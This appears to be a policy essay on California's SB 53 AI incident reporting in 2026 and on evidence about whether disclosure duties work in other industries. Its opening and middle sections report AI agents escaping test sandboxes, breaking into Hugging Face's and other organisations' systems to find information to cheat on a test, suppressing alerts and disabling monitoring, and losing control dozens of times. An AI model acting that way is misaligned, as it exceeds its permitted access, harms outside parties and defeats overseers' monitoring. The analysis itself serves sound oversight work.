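The best-known attack was on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had reduced its models' guardrails because it was testing them in what was supposed to be an isolated environment. The models got onto the internet and into Hugging Face's servers, looking for secret information that would help them cheat on the test, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). California alleges that hundreds of agents took part over about two and a half days, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*.

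Hugging Face announced the break-in before OpenAI did. According to its August 2026 technical report, OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents a week after it ended. OpenAI told the public the next day.

| Incident | When it happened | How it became public | Was it a "critical safety incident" under SB 53? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face announced a break-in on 16 July; OpenAI took responsibility on 21 July | Apparently not |
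| Anthropic's Claude models broke into three outside organisations during tests | From April | Anthropic announced it on 30 July | Apparently not |
| OpenAI's agents interacted in unexpected ways with websites of the SEC and the Census Bureau | Summer | OpenAI disclosed it in late September, after reviewing its models' activity | Apparently not |
| Agents working inside OpenAI were able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring | By early October | OpenAI reported it in early October | Possibly, as deception |
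| OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing | By mid-November | California's attorney general published the figure on 16 November, citing OpenAI's own admission to his office | Depends on the incident |

*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (Associated Press, 2026) gives the date of OpenAI's announcement and the account of the disabled monitoring. *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* (CBS News) covers the government websites. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (NPR, 2026) reports that Meta has also said its AI systems hacked into places they shouldn't have.

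The attorney general also alleges in his complaint that OpenAI's agents got into foreign government databases containing sensitive health information. No court has tested his claims. The 80 incidents presumably vary a great deal in severity, and it is hard to say whether 80 is a lot without knowing how many tests OpenAI ran.

### Which incidents companies had to report

Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that SB 53 didn't cover the Hugging Face attack and that Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, calls the omission a mistake. Three of the law's four kinds of critical safety incident require that somebody has already been harmed, and the attack did no serious damage, according to TheWrap's article *Rob Bonta*.

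The fourth kind, deception that materially raises catastrophic risk, doesn't require an injury. An agent that suppresses monitoring alerts during a company's ordinary work seems to come close to qualifying. The Hugging Face attack is harder to classify. The exclusion for tests built to provoke deception probably doesn't apply, since this was a hacking test, but escaping through an unmonitored gap isn't obviously deception. The developer initially decides whether to file, and outsiders can't easily check that decision because filings are confidential.

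In August, OpenAI asked California to broaden SB 53, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. It wanted the law to require developers to monitor models in training or testing for conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and expose confidential information. That requirement would have covered the Hugging Face attack, but it might not have covered the visits to government websites unless the agents bypassed a security control there.

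The monitoring requirement would also help developers notice incidents they would otherwise miss, which a longer list of reportable incidents would not do. NPR reports that OpenAI admitted after the attack that it hadn't monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important.

Some of these attacks may fall outside the EU's definition of a serious incident too, since it also requires actual harm. Otherwise, the EU should be the better place to see whether reports change decisions, because the European Commission's AI Office both receives the reports and enforces the AI Act. It could respond with a formal request for information or an order to one company, without waiting for a legislature. Those exchanges can be confidential, so outsiders trying to judge the reports' effect would have to look for revisions to the Code of Practice or official guidance that cite what companies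 had reported.

### What California has received

California's Office of Emergency Services runs an online portal for SB 53 reports, described on its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. Members of the public can also use it to report critical safety incidents, so a victim such as Hugging Face can report an incident that meets the definition without waiting for the developer. The page doesn't give the number of reports the office has received.

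The office has until 1 January 2027 to start publishing its anonymised yearly summaries, according to the National Law Review. The attorney general must start publishing similar summaries of whistleblower reports. The law therefore did not yet require the state to publish anything when the governor announced his new proposals in November.

The first summary may also be hard to interpret. If it lists no critical safety incidents, the year may have been very safe, or a single company may have lost control of its agents 80 times without hurting anybody.

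The internal risk summaries might have been more useful to the governor's advisers, since several of these incidents began inside companies. Large developers file them quarterly by default, so each should have sent about three by November. But the statute, as CounselStack prints it, requires the office to limit access to staff with "a specific need to know", so few people in the state government are likely to have read them.

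The reports may still have had some influence. The state's Government Operations Agency consulted the Office of Emergency Services while writing the November proposals, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. Someone who had read the filings could have influenced the proposals without revealing what the filings contained. The lack of any visible effect is therefore only weak evidence that the reports had none, but supporters of reporting also can't point to an effect.

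### From the attacks to new proposals

The three state laws were meant to inform later rules, but the first response from the legislators who had just passed them was to ask companies to act. On 4 September Wiener, Alex Bores of New York and Daniel Didech of Illinois called on the leading developers to negotiate a pact on the pace of AI development, with outside verification. They said the pact wouldn't replace government action, but they expected AI to advance faster than governments could currently act.

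Two weeks later, on 18 September, Governor Newsom gave state agencies until 16 November to recommend changes to the law. The recommendations were to include outside evaluators at AI companies, independent checks of the companies' safety frameworks, a way to shut models down, and reporting of "a range of loss-of-control incidents". CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* describes the order as a response to public alarm about AI, and notes that he had vetoed some of the same measures in 2024.

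The agencies' report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came out in November. Newsom presented it on the 18th, 120 days after OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face. The table lists the proposals as CalMatters reported them in *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

| Proposal | Earlier California law or bill | Evidence from 2026 that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
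| Developers must show they can shut a model down, and the state can order them to do it | SB 1047 required developers to be able to shut models down | Agents that escaped from tests |
| Compulsory testing by licensed outside auditors | SB 1047 required audits; SB 53 dropped them | The same escapes, and an evaluator's testimony about pressure on auditors |
| More kinds of incident reported, within 48 hours | SB 53 has a narrow definition and a 15-day deadline | Attacks that apparently fell outside the definition |
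| Whistleblower protection for contractors and former employees | SB 53 protects a narrower group | Warnings from current and former AI company staff |
| State power to limit the use of AI to design AI, and disclosure of the computing power used for it | Neither bill had such a limit | Warnings from researchers and company leaders |

Most of these ideas were not new, but information can be valuable just by changing which existing option looks best. Newsom's reversal fits that pattern fairly well.

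In the earlier example, a regulator with a prior of 10% should impose the strict rule once the probability of high risk passes 20%. This means her odds have to rise from 1:9 to 1:4, a factor of 2.25. An attack like the one on Hugging Face should therefore change her decision if it is more than 2.25 times as likely when the risk is high as when it is low. This seems plausible for an attack that no person directed, though someone who already expected capable agents to break out of badly secured tests would learn less from it.

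In the same few weeks, a researcher also resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could "kill all humans", and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development. Newsom is widely expected to run for president, and voters were worried. One case is not enough to tell how much each of these mattered. Public alarm can also change a rule without improving it, and only an improvement counts towards the value of information.

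One of the proposals would make later reports more valuable by adding the trigger for action that SB 53 lacks. It would let officials order a developer to halt a model if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk that humans would lose control of the model. The order would take effect immediately, though the developer could challenge it in court. The state would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat, and lift the order once the danger had passed. After each order, the Office of Emergency Services would investigate and update its safety guidance. "Compelling evidence" is vague, but people reading incident reports would have something to look for, and officials would have the power to act on it. The licensed auditors would also have to give the state their unredacted findings.

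These recommendations need legislation to take effect, and legislators can introduce bills from 7 December. SB 53 was signed in September and took effect the following January. A new law on the same calendar would take effect in January 2028, nearly 18 months after the attack on Hugging Face. A special session, which Newsom has suggested, could be quicker. Much depends on his successor, Xavier Becerra, who has promised to move quickly on incident reporting and shutdown powers.

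Newsom also signed two laws in 2026 that set up a system for verifying and registering AI auditors but don't require developers to hire one. He later ordered agencies to put the laws into effect sooner.

### Who supplied the facts

Neither a 15-day nor a 48-hour reporting deadline would have added much in the Hugging Face case, because OpenAI went public the day after it traced the attack to its own agents. OpenAI may have had little choice, since Hugging Face had already announced a break-in and might have found the source itself. OpenAI's prompt disclosure therefore doesn't show that companies will volunteer incidents that nobody else has noticed.

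The attorney general's investigation is better evidence on that point. California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal inquiry in September and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of the month. *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) describes the subpoena as part of a broader inquiry into cybersecurity incidents at the company. Bonta says OpenAI then admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times, which NPR reports is more than the company had disclosed publicly or outside researchers had found.

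If the figure is right, voluntary disclosure left out many incidents. A broad reporting duty might have revealed them months earlier, without anyone having to know what to ask. Bonta knew to ask largely because the attack on Hugging Face had been in the news.

The state got less information from its subpoena of OpenAI than it wanted. The Vanguard's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), citing CyberScoop, quotes the complaint as saying that OpenAI supplied "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) cites Bonta's office as saying that the company hasn't answered the state's detailed questions. OpenAI disagrees, pointing to its own technical report, an independent report that it commissioned and published, and its notices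 to affected organisations. It says that every major AI lab has identified the same problem and that the lawsuit singles OpenAI out.

Bonta's suit, filed on 16 November, accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and violating the state's Unfair Competition Law. Both grounds are much older than SB 53. He is seeking a court order requiring OpenAI to monitor its models and secure its test environments, and a penalty of $2,500 per violation, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). If the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, the penalty would be $200,000, but it could count them differently. The order would matter far more than the money because it would in effect set a safety standard for one company. In this case, information led to a public decision without new legislation, and Bonta has agreed that his enforcement could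 also encourage legislators to act.

At a California Senate hearing in October, Rif Saurous of METR said that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies so that the companies keep working with them. The November report suggests that the state consider assigning auditors itself, which would relieve that pressure. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments to SB 53 narrowed whom it protects. The state may lose a lot of useful information as a result if insiders are the people most likely to know about incidents with no outside victim. The state also accuses OpenAI of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety.

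The facts that visibly prompted California to act came from a victim, companies' own announcements, an official investigation and people who work in the industry. SB 53 apparently didn't require reports on most of these incidents, so this doesn't show that compulsory reports are useless. In February, when the law had been in force for about a month, Wiener said it was too soon to judge it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). By November there was enough evidence to judge the law's definition of an incident, which didn't cover the year's most important one, but not enough to judge how officials would treat a serious report that met the definition.

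### Sorting reports and finding people to read them

A wider definition would bring in many more reports. In the Carnegie Endowment's report on implementing SB 53, Ziosi and colleagues list early choices that will shape how California manages AI risks for years, including how to sort incident information, which companies the law should cover, and how detailed their safety frameworks should be. They also say that California will need to make sure it receives enough information on serious incidents.

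The 80 incidents at OpenAI give a rough idea of the workload. If each of five to ten frontier companies reported 80 a year, the state would receive 400 to 800 reports. If each report took three working days to handle, the state would need roughly five to eleven full-time analysts, and more if the reports arrived within 48 hours and the analysts had to chase missing details. This expense is modest compared with the billions of dollars at stake in the earlier examples. The state may find it harder to hire people who can tell a harmless sandbox escape from the start of a more serious incident.

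The Carnegie report's list of contributors shows that, by the time of publication, one of its writers had moved to the Office of Emergency Services, another had gone to Anthropic, and a member of its advisory group had joined OpenAI. Three job changes prove little about the labour market, but a state agency that wants experts in frontier AI policy will have to recruit from the same small pool as the companies it oversees.

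### The federal government

Federal officials had access to the same news as California's but responded differently. On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed voluntary safety standards. Trump had dismissed calls for a slowdown as a "conspiracy", according to CalMatters. By then Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had introduced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently, and Representative Ted Lieu had introduced an AI Kill Switch Act.

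Decision theory can explain why the same evidence led one government to act and not another. If the president's estimate of the risk started far below his threshold for acting, one attack that did little damage wouldn't raise it enough. He might also accept that the risk is substantial but think that falling behind China would be worse, which would raise his threshold.

Federal politicians have also tried to stop states from making their own AI rules. In 2025 Congress considered and rejected a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. Supporters then tried to add a similar provision to the annual defence bill, over the objections of 36 attorneys general, according to *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up* (California Attorney General's Office). In December 2025 Trump signed an order telling the US attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state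 AI laws in court, The Signal's *Newsom signs order requiring AI companies to prevent misuse* (2026) reports. The order doesn't cancel SB 53 by itself. That would take a court ruling or an act of Congress.

The threat still lowers the value of the information California collects, because a report that leads to a state rule is worth nothing if the federal government then blocks the rule. The figures from the earlier example show how much this could matter, assuming the reporting duty survives and still costs $0.3 billion.

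| What the report is worth if nobody blocks the resulting rule | Chance of a federal block at which the duty stops paying for itself |
|---|---|
| $1.4 billion, with a prompt report and a legislature that always acts on it | 79% |
| $0.56 billion, after delay and with a legislature that acts half the time | 46% |
| $0.37 billion, if there is also a one-in-three chance that the facts would have come out anyway | 20% |

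The last row may be closest to what happened in 2026, when the most important facts came out anyway. Few people who follow the dispute would confidently put the chance of a federal block below 20%.

These figures are based on only California using the reports. Congress could use them too, and Wiener, who has won a seat there, has promised to introduce AI safety legislation. If the federal government blocked California's safety standards but left its reporting requirement in place, Congress could still draw on the reports when writing a national law. If it blocked both, Congress would have to rely on what companies chose to tell it, or pass its own reporting requirement and wait for the first reports.

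## Whether disclosure lowers risk without further rules

A federal block on state AI rules would destroy much of the informational value of California's reports, but the duty to report might still make developers more careful. That could happen in six ways:

1. Managers discover problems because they have to measure something and write it down.
2. Companies fix what they would be embarrassed to publish.
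3. Customers and investors favour safer companies.
4. Published promises become something an attorney general or a court can enforce.
5. Employees gain a written standard to point to when they report a breach.
6. Prompt notice of an incident lets other people protect themselves.

Economists have measured the effects of disclosure in several other industries. Most of their studies concern measurement, embarrassment and market pressure, and the best compare companies that had to disclose with similar companies that didn't.

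### Drinking water and mines

The 1996 amendments to the Safe Drinking Water Act require American water suppliers to report any violations of water quality standards to their customers every year. Suppliers with more than 500 customers must publish the report, for example in a local newspaper, and those with at least 10,000 must also mail it. Bennear and Olmstead (2008), in *The Impacts of the "Right to Know"*, studied 517 suppliers in Massachusetts from 1990 to 2003. They estimated that having to mail the reports reduced larger suppliers' violations by 30% to 44%, and their more severe health violations by 40% to 57%.

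Baker, Bennear and Olmstead (2022), in *Does Information Disclosure Reduce Drinking Water Violations in the United States?*, extended the analysis to the whole country by matching similar suppliers that faced different disclosure requirements. Disclosure cut health violations by about 33%, and the effect lasted at least four years. Mailing the report to customers had little reliably detectable extra effect, so it may not have mattered much whether they saw it. Customers could hardly have taken their business elsewhere, because nearly all suppliers are local monopolies and households drink perhaps 3% of the water they buy. The effect also didn't vary with customers' incomes or politics. By elimination, Baker and colleagues think that managers probably learned something from compiling the reports and improved their processes, but the study had no data on those processes.

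Suppliers may instead have learned when and where to take samples to avoid detecting violations. Earlier research found that some suppliers had done this. To check for it nationally, Baker and colleagues would have needed the paper records of more than 46,000 suppliers.

Mines offer a cleaner test of publicity. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required SEC-registered mine owners to include their safety records in their financial reports. Those records were already public elsewhere, so Christensen, Floyd and colleagues (2016), in *The Real Effects of Mandatory Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports*, could isolate the effect of showing them to investors. According to Woody's summary in *Academics Assess Benefits of Disclosure as Tool for Social Change*, the affected mines received about 11% fewer citations per hour of inspection and had 13% fewer injuries than other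 mines. Their productivity also fell, which is a cost, but it suggests that they changed how they worked.

An early version of the study, *Can Securities Regulation Solve Social Problems?*, found that companies lost an average of 0.39% of their value when they disclosed that inspectors had ordered them to deal with an imminent danger. For a company worth $10 billion, that is $39 million, while the largest fine for one violation of California's SB 53 is $1 million.

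### The Toxics Release Inventory

People who favour disclosure most often cite the Toxics Release Inventory, but the evidence for its direct effect is weaker. Since 1987 American manufacturers have had to report how much of each listed chemical every plant releases, and EPA publishes the figures. Reported releases fell by 46% between 1988 and 1999, according to *Disclosure of Toxic Releases in the United States* (Graham and Miller, 2001), with most of the fall in the first five years. Nobody had tracked these releases before 1987, so there is no earlier trend to compare the fall with.

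Some of the reported improvement came from changes in reporting rather than real reductions. Graham and Miller cite a study that attributed half of the reduction in reported waste between 1991 and 1994 to such changes. For instance, a plant might reclassify a recycling activity as part of production. Plants also don't have to report a chemical if they use less than a set amount. Bennear (2008), in *What do we really know?*, estimated that up to 40% of the reported decline in Massachusetts may have come from plants that no longer had to report. If the same share applied nationally, which nobody has shown, the 46% fall would shrink to about 28%.

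De Marchi and Hamilton (2006), in *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data*, compared plants' reported emissions with readings from EPA's own air monitors and found that the monitors did not always confirm large reported drops. The reported figures for lead and nitric acid also lacked the pattern of first digits that De Marchi and Hamilton expected from the monitor data, which suggests that plants weren't estimating those emissions accurately.

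In *Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions*, Bui (2005) found that oil refineries had become substantially cleaner, but that much of the improvement was a by-product of ordinary limits on other air pollutants. Earlier studies had reported that share prices fell when EPA published the emissions figures, but Bui found almost no significant effect for oil companies after adjusting for the news reaching them all on the same day. She concluded that disclosure most probably worked through state and local governments, which used the data to regulate more strictly.

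That is an informational benefit, and the inventory had one nationally too. In 1985 Representative Henry Waxman estimated that companies released 80 million pounds of toxic chemicals into the air each year, and industry dismissed the figure as paranoia. The first reports showed 2.7 billion pounds, about 34 times as much. According to Graham and Miller, the totals gave momentum to the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1990, which required new controls on toxic air emissions. GAO later found that nearly all of EPA's programme offices used the data. The inventory therefore supports the informational case for reporting at least as well as the direct one.

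It also shows how companies respond to a crude measure. EPA published releases in pounds, without adjusting for how toxic each chemical was or how many people it reached. Executives wanted to get off the lists of top polluters before the next edition, so they had more reason to cut large releases of a fairly mild chemical than small releases of a dangerous one. Ranking AI developers by number of incidents would create a similar incentive.

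### Greenhouse gases and the threat of regulation

EPA justified greenhouse gas reporting by its usefulness for future climate policy, but reporting plants seem to have cut their emissions without waiting for that policy. Tomar (2023), in *Greenhouse Gas Disclosure and Emissions Benchmarking*, compared American plants with plants in the same industries in Canada, where disclosure began in 2004. American plants' emissions fell by 7.9% in the two years after EPA published the first data. Differences between plants in the same industry also narrowed by 20% to 31%, probably because managers could now compare their emissions with their rivals'.

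*Can a Greenhouse Gas Disclosure Rule Lead to Emissions Reductions?* (2023), Tomar's summary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, adds that emissions didn't change significantly while plants measured them and reported only to EPA. This private phase was brief, but the result counts against the idea that measurement alone changes behaviour. It also suggests that the risk summaries AI developers file confidentially in California may do little directly to lower risk.

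The cuts were larger at plants whose senators favoured climate action, so companies were probably responding partly to the threat of legislation. This benefit doesn't belong clearly to either justification, because it required no new rule, but companies might not have made the cuts if they had known that no rule could follow. A federal ban on state AI rules could therefore reduce the direct benefits of reporting as well as the informational ones.

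Companies can also move their emissions to plants that don't have to report. NBER's *Emissions Disclosure Requirements Lower CO₂ Output* (2021) summarises a study of power plants, which must report if they emit more than 25,000 tons of carbon dioxide a year. Emission rates at the reporting plants fell by 7%, and by 11% at those owned by S&P 500 companies. But companies that also owned smaller plants seem to have shifted production to them, and emission rates there rose by 25% to 56%. In the journal version, Yang, Muller and Liang report that the reduction disappears at the company level. Bauckloh, Klein and colleagues similarly found that affected companies improved their carbon intensity but not their total emissions. Tomar studied the plants that report, so his comparison may have missed this shift.

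An AI developer could avoid disclosure requirements by moving risky work to models trained just below the computing threshold. California's revenue threshold is harder to avoid because it includes affiliates' revenue.

### When nobody uses the information

The legal scholars Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argue in *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014) that compulsory disclosure hardly ever works. They review its failures, from mortgage forms to medical consent, and argue that people don't read disclosures, can't understand them, or don't use them. Legislators keep requiring more because disclosure seems cheap and few people oppose it. In a study of online software shoppers published the same year, Yannis Bakos, Florencia Marotta-Wurgler and David Trossen found that only one or two in every 1,000 opened the licence agreement.

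This criticism is strongest for documents that consumers are supposed to read before making an unfamiliar decision. It doesn't explain the drinking-water results, since violations fell even though few customers could act on the reports. The likely readers of AI safety reports are rival developers, large customers, journalists and state lawyers. They are better at reading long documents than mortgage applicants are, but they could still have too many to read.

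Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil are more hopeful in *Full Disclosure* (2007). They argue that disclosure works when it becomes part of decisions people already make. People need the information in a usable form when they are deciding, and the company has to notice their choices and respond. One of their examples is the hygiene letter grade that Los Angeles restaurants have displayed in their windows since 1998.

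Even that example is disputed. In 2003 the economists Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie estimated that the restaurant hygiene grades had reduced hospital admissions for food-borne illness by about 20%. Daniel Ho and colleagues re-examined the question in 2019 and found no such effect. A large salmonella outbreak had hit southern California before the grades began, so illness would have fallen afterwards anyway.

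### Which routes are open for frontier AI

Customers get an AI transparency report at the right time, when the developer releases the model. But they can't easily compare developers, and they have little reason to care about harm to strangers. Investors don't seem to make up for this. Only 1% of the AI incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues matched to SEC filings led the company to make incident-specific revisions to its risk disclosures. They also cite research showing that share prices react less to an AI incident if the company had already disclosed the risk. Disclosure might therefore reduce the pressure a developer faces from investors.

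Comparison between rivals is a more promising way for disclosure to lower risk. There are few frontier developers, and their engineers can understand each other's reports. If one developer describes a cheap safeguard that works, the others can copy it. However, AI reports have no common unit, unlike greenhouse gas reports, which let plants compare their emissions in tons.

Enforceable promises have the firmest legal basis, because under SB 53 California's attorney general can penalise a large developer for breaking its own framework. Promises may also matter in American negligence cases, where courts ask what precautions were reasonable and where, Kierans and colleagues argue, voluntary AI standards already carry weight. A developer that skipped a precaution it had publicly called necessary would find it hard to argue that nobody could have expected it to take that precaution. But a developer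 can avoid this problem by promising less. SB 53 requires it to publish and justify any material change to its framework within 30 days, but doesn't forbid the change.

A specific framework also helps employees report breaches. An engineer who sees a manager skip a test can report a breach only if the company had promised to run that test. No one seems to have measured this effect, and SB 53 protects only some of the people who might make such a report.

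The value of fast notice is easier to calculate. Suppose ten companies share a weakness that an AI agent has exploited elsewhere, and each has a 2% daily chance of a similar break-in that would cost it $100 million. If they can fix the weakness as soon as they hear about it, warning them after three days instead of 15 saves them a combined $200 million or so on average. But SB 53 requires the developer to tell the state, not the companies at risk, so the saving also depends on officials passing the warning on.

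### What AI developers have done so far

The best evidence that publicity changes AI products comes from an outside audit. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published error rates for facial-analysis software from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii. All three products performed worst on darker-skinned women. In 2019 Buolamwini and Inioluwa Deborah Raji reported that all three companies had released new versions, with error rates for that group 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points lower. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, had error rates of 31% and 23% for the same group. Buolamwini and Gebru gave every company the same test and published the results by company name, whereas frontier developers mostly choose their own tests. The fault they exposed was also easy for customers to understand.

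Publicity has done less to hold frontier developers to their voluntary promises. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without the safety documentation that usually comes with a new model, and published a brief version about three weeks later, after criticism. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its *Preparedness Framework* to say that it might relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to announce any such change, which is better than making it silently, but this openness didn't prevent the company from weakening its commitment.

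There doesn't seem to be good evidence yet that a legal duty to disclose has changed a frontier developer's conduct. SB 53 required OpenAI to publish a framework and file risk summaries, but this didn't ensure that the company monitored its agents adequately, although it might have lost control of them even more often without the law. For companies that already published frameworks, the law's main direct effect may be to stop them from withdrawing the documents altogether.

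Measuring the effect will be hard. To have a good chance of detecting a fall as large as the one in drinking-water violations, the state would need to have counted about 120 incidents before the law and 80 after it, but nobody kept a reliable count before the law. The studies of water and mines could measure the effect of disclosure because officials had recorded violations and injuries for years before companies had to publicise them. AI reporting is closer to the Toxics Release Inventory, which has no counts from before disclosure began.

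### The duties compared

The table gives a judgement for each duty, based on this evidence and on what happened in California in 2026.

| Duty | Main direct route | Main informational use | Which the evidence supports better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | The attorney general can enforce the developer's promises | Shows which safeguards developers consider feasible | Direct, but only if the promises are specific, and nobody has measured the effect |
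| Transparency report with a new model | Rivals compare themselves and copy good practice | Shows which safeguards are becoming common | Direct, if reports become comparable, as greenhouse gas data are |
| Evaluation results | Developers fix flaws they would have to publish | Helps decide whether a capability needs a new rule | Direct when outsiders set the test, as with facial analysis; weak for both when the developer does |
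| Internal risk summary | Managers look for risks they have to describe | Warns officials about models the public can't see | Informational, though weakly; private greenhouse gas reports changed nothing |
| Incident notice | Others can contain the damage | Shows which failures happen and how often | Informational; toxic release totals helped change federal law, and news of AI attacks changed California's plans |

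A disclosure duty designed to hold developers to their promises can work against the goal of informing regulators. Penalties for broken promises encourage developers to write vague safety frameworks, from which a regulator can learn little about which safeguards are feasible.

Publicity can also make companies less candid. Gipper, Sampson and Shi (2026), in *Do Firms Manipulate Their Carbon Emissions Reporting?*, studied 480 public controversies over companies' effects on the climate, comparing the emissions those companies reported with estimates from a model. The companies underreported their emissions for four years after a controversy. An AI developer that has just been in the news might likewise become less forthcoming, when officials most need to know what else has gone wrong. California's lawsuit against OpenAI may also make other developers less willing to disclose incidents, because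 the figure of 80 incidents came from OpenAI's own admission.

The regulator from the earlier example can compare the two effects. Her prior is 10%, and a confidential report that flags 80% of high-risk cases lowers her expected cost from $6 billion to $4.6 billion. Suppose that publishing the reports makes developers less candid, so that they flag only 60% of high-risk cases, with false alarms still at 20%. Publication is then better only if it makes developers careful enough to cut the probability of high risk to below about 7.7%, a 23% reduction. The reduction in drinking-water violations was larger, but the reductions in mining injuries and greenhouse gas emissions were smaller.
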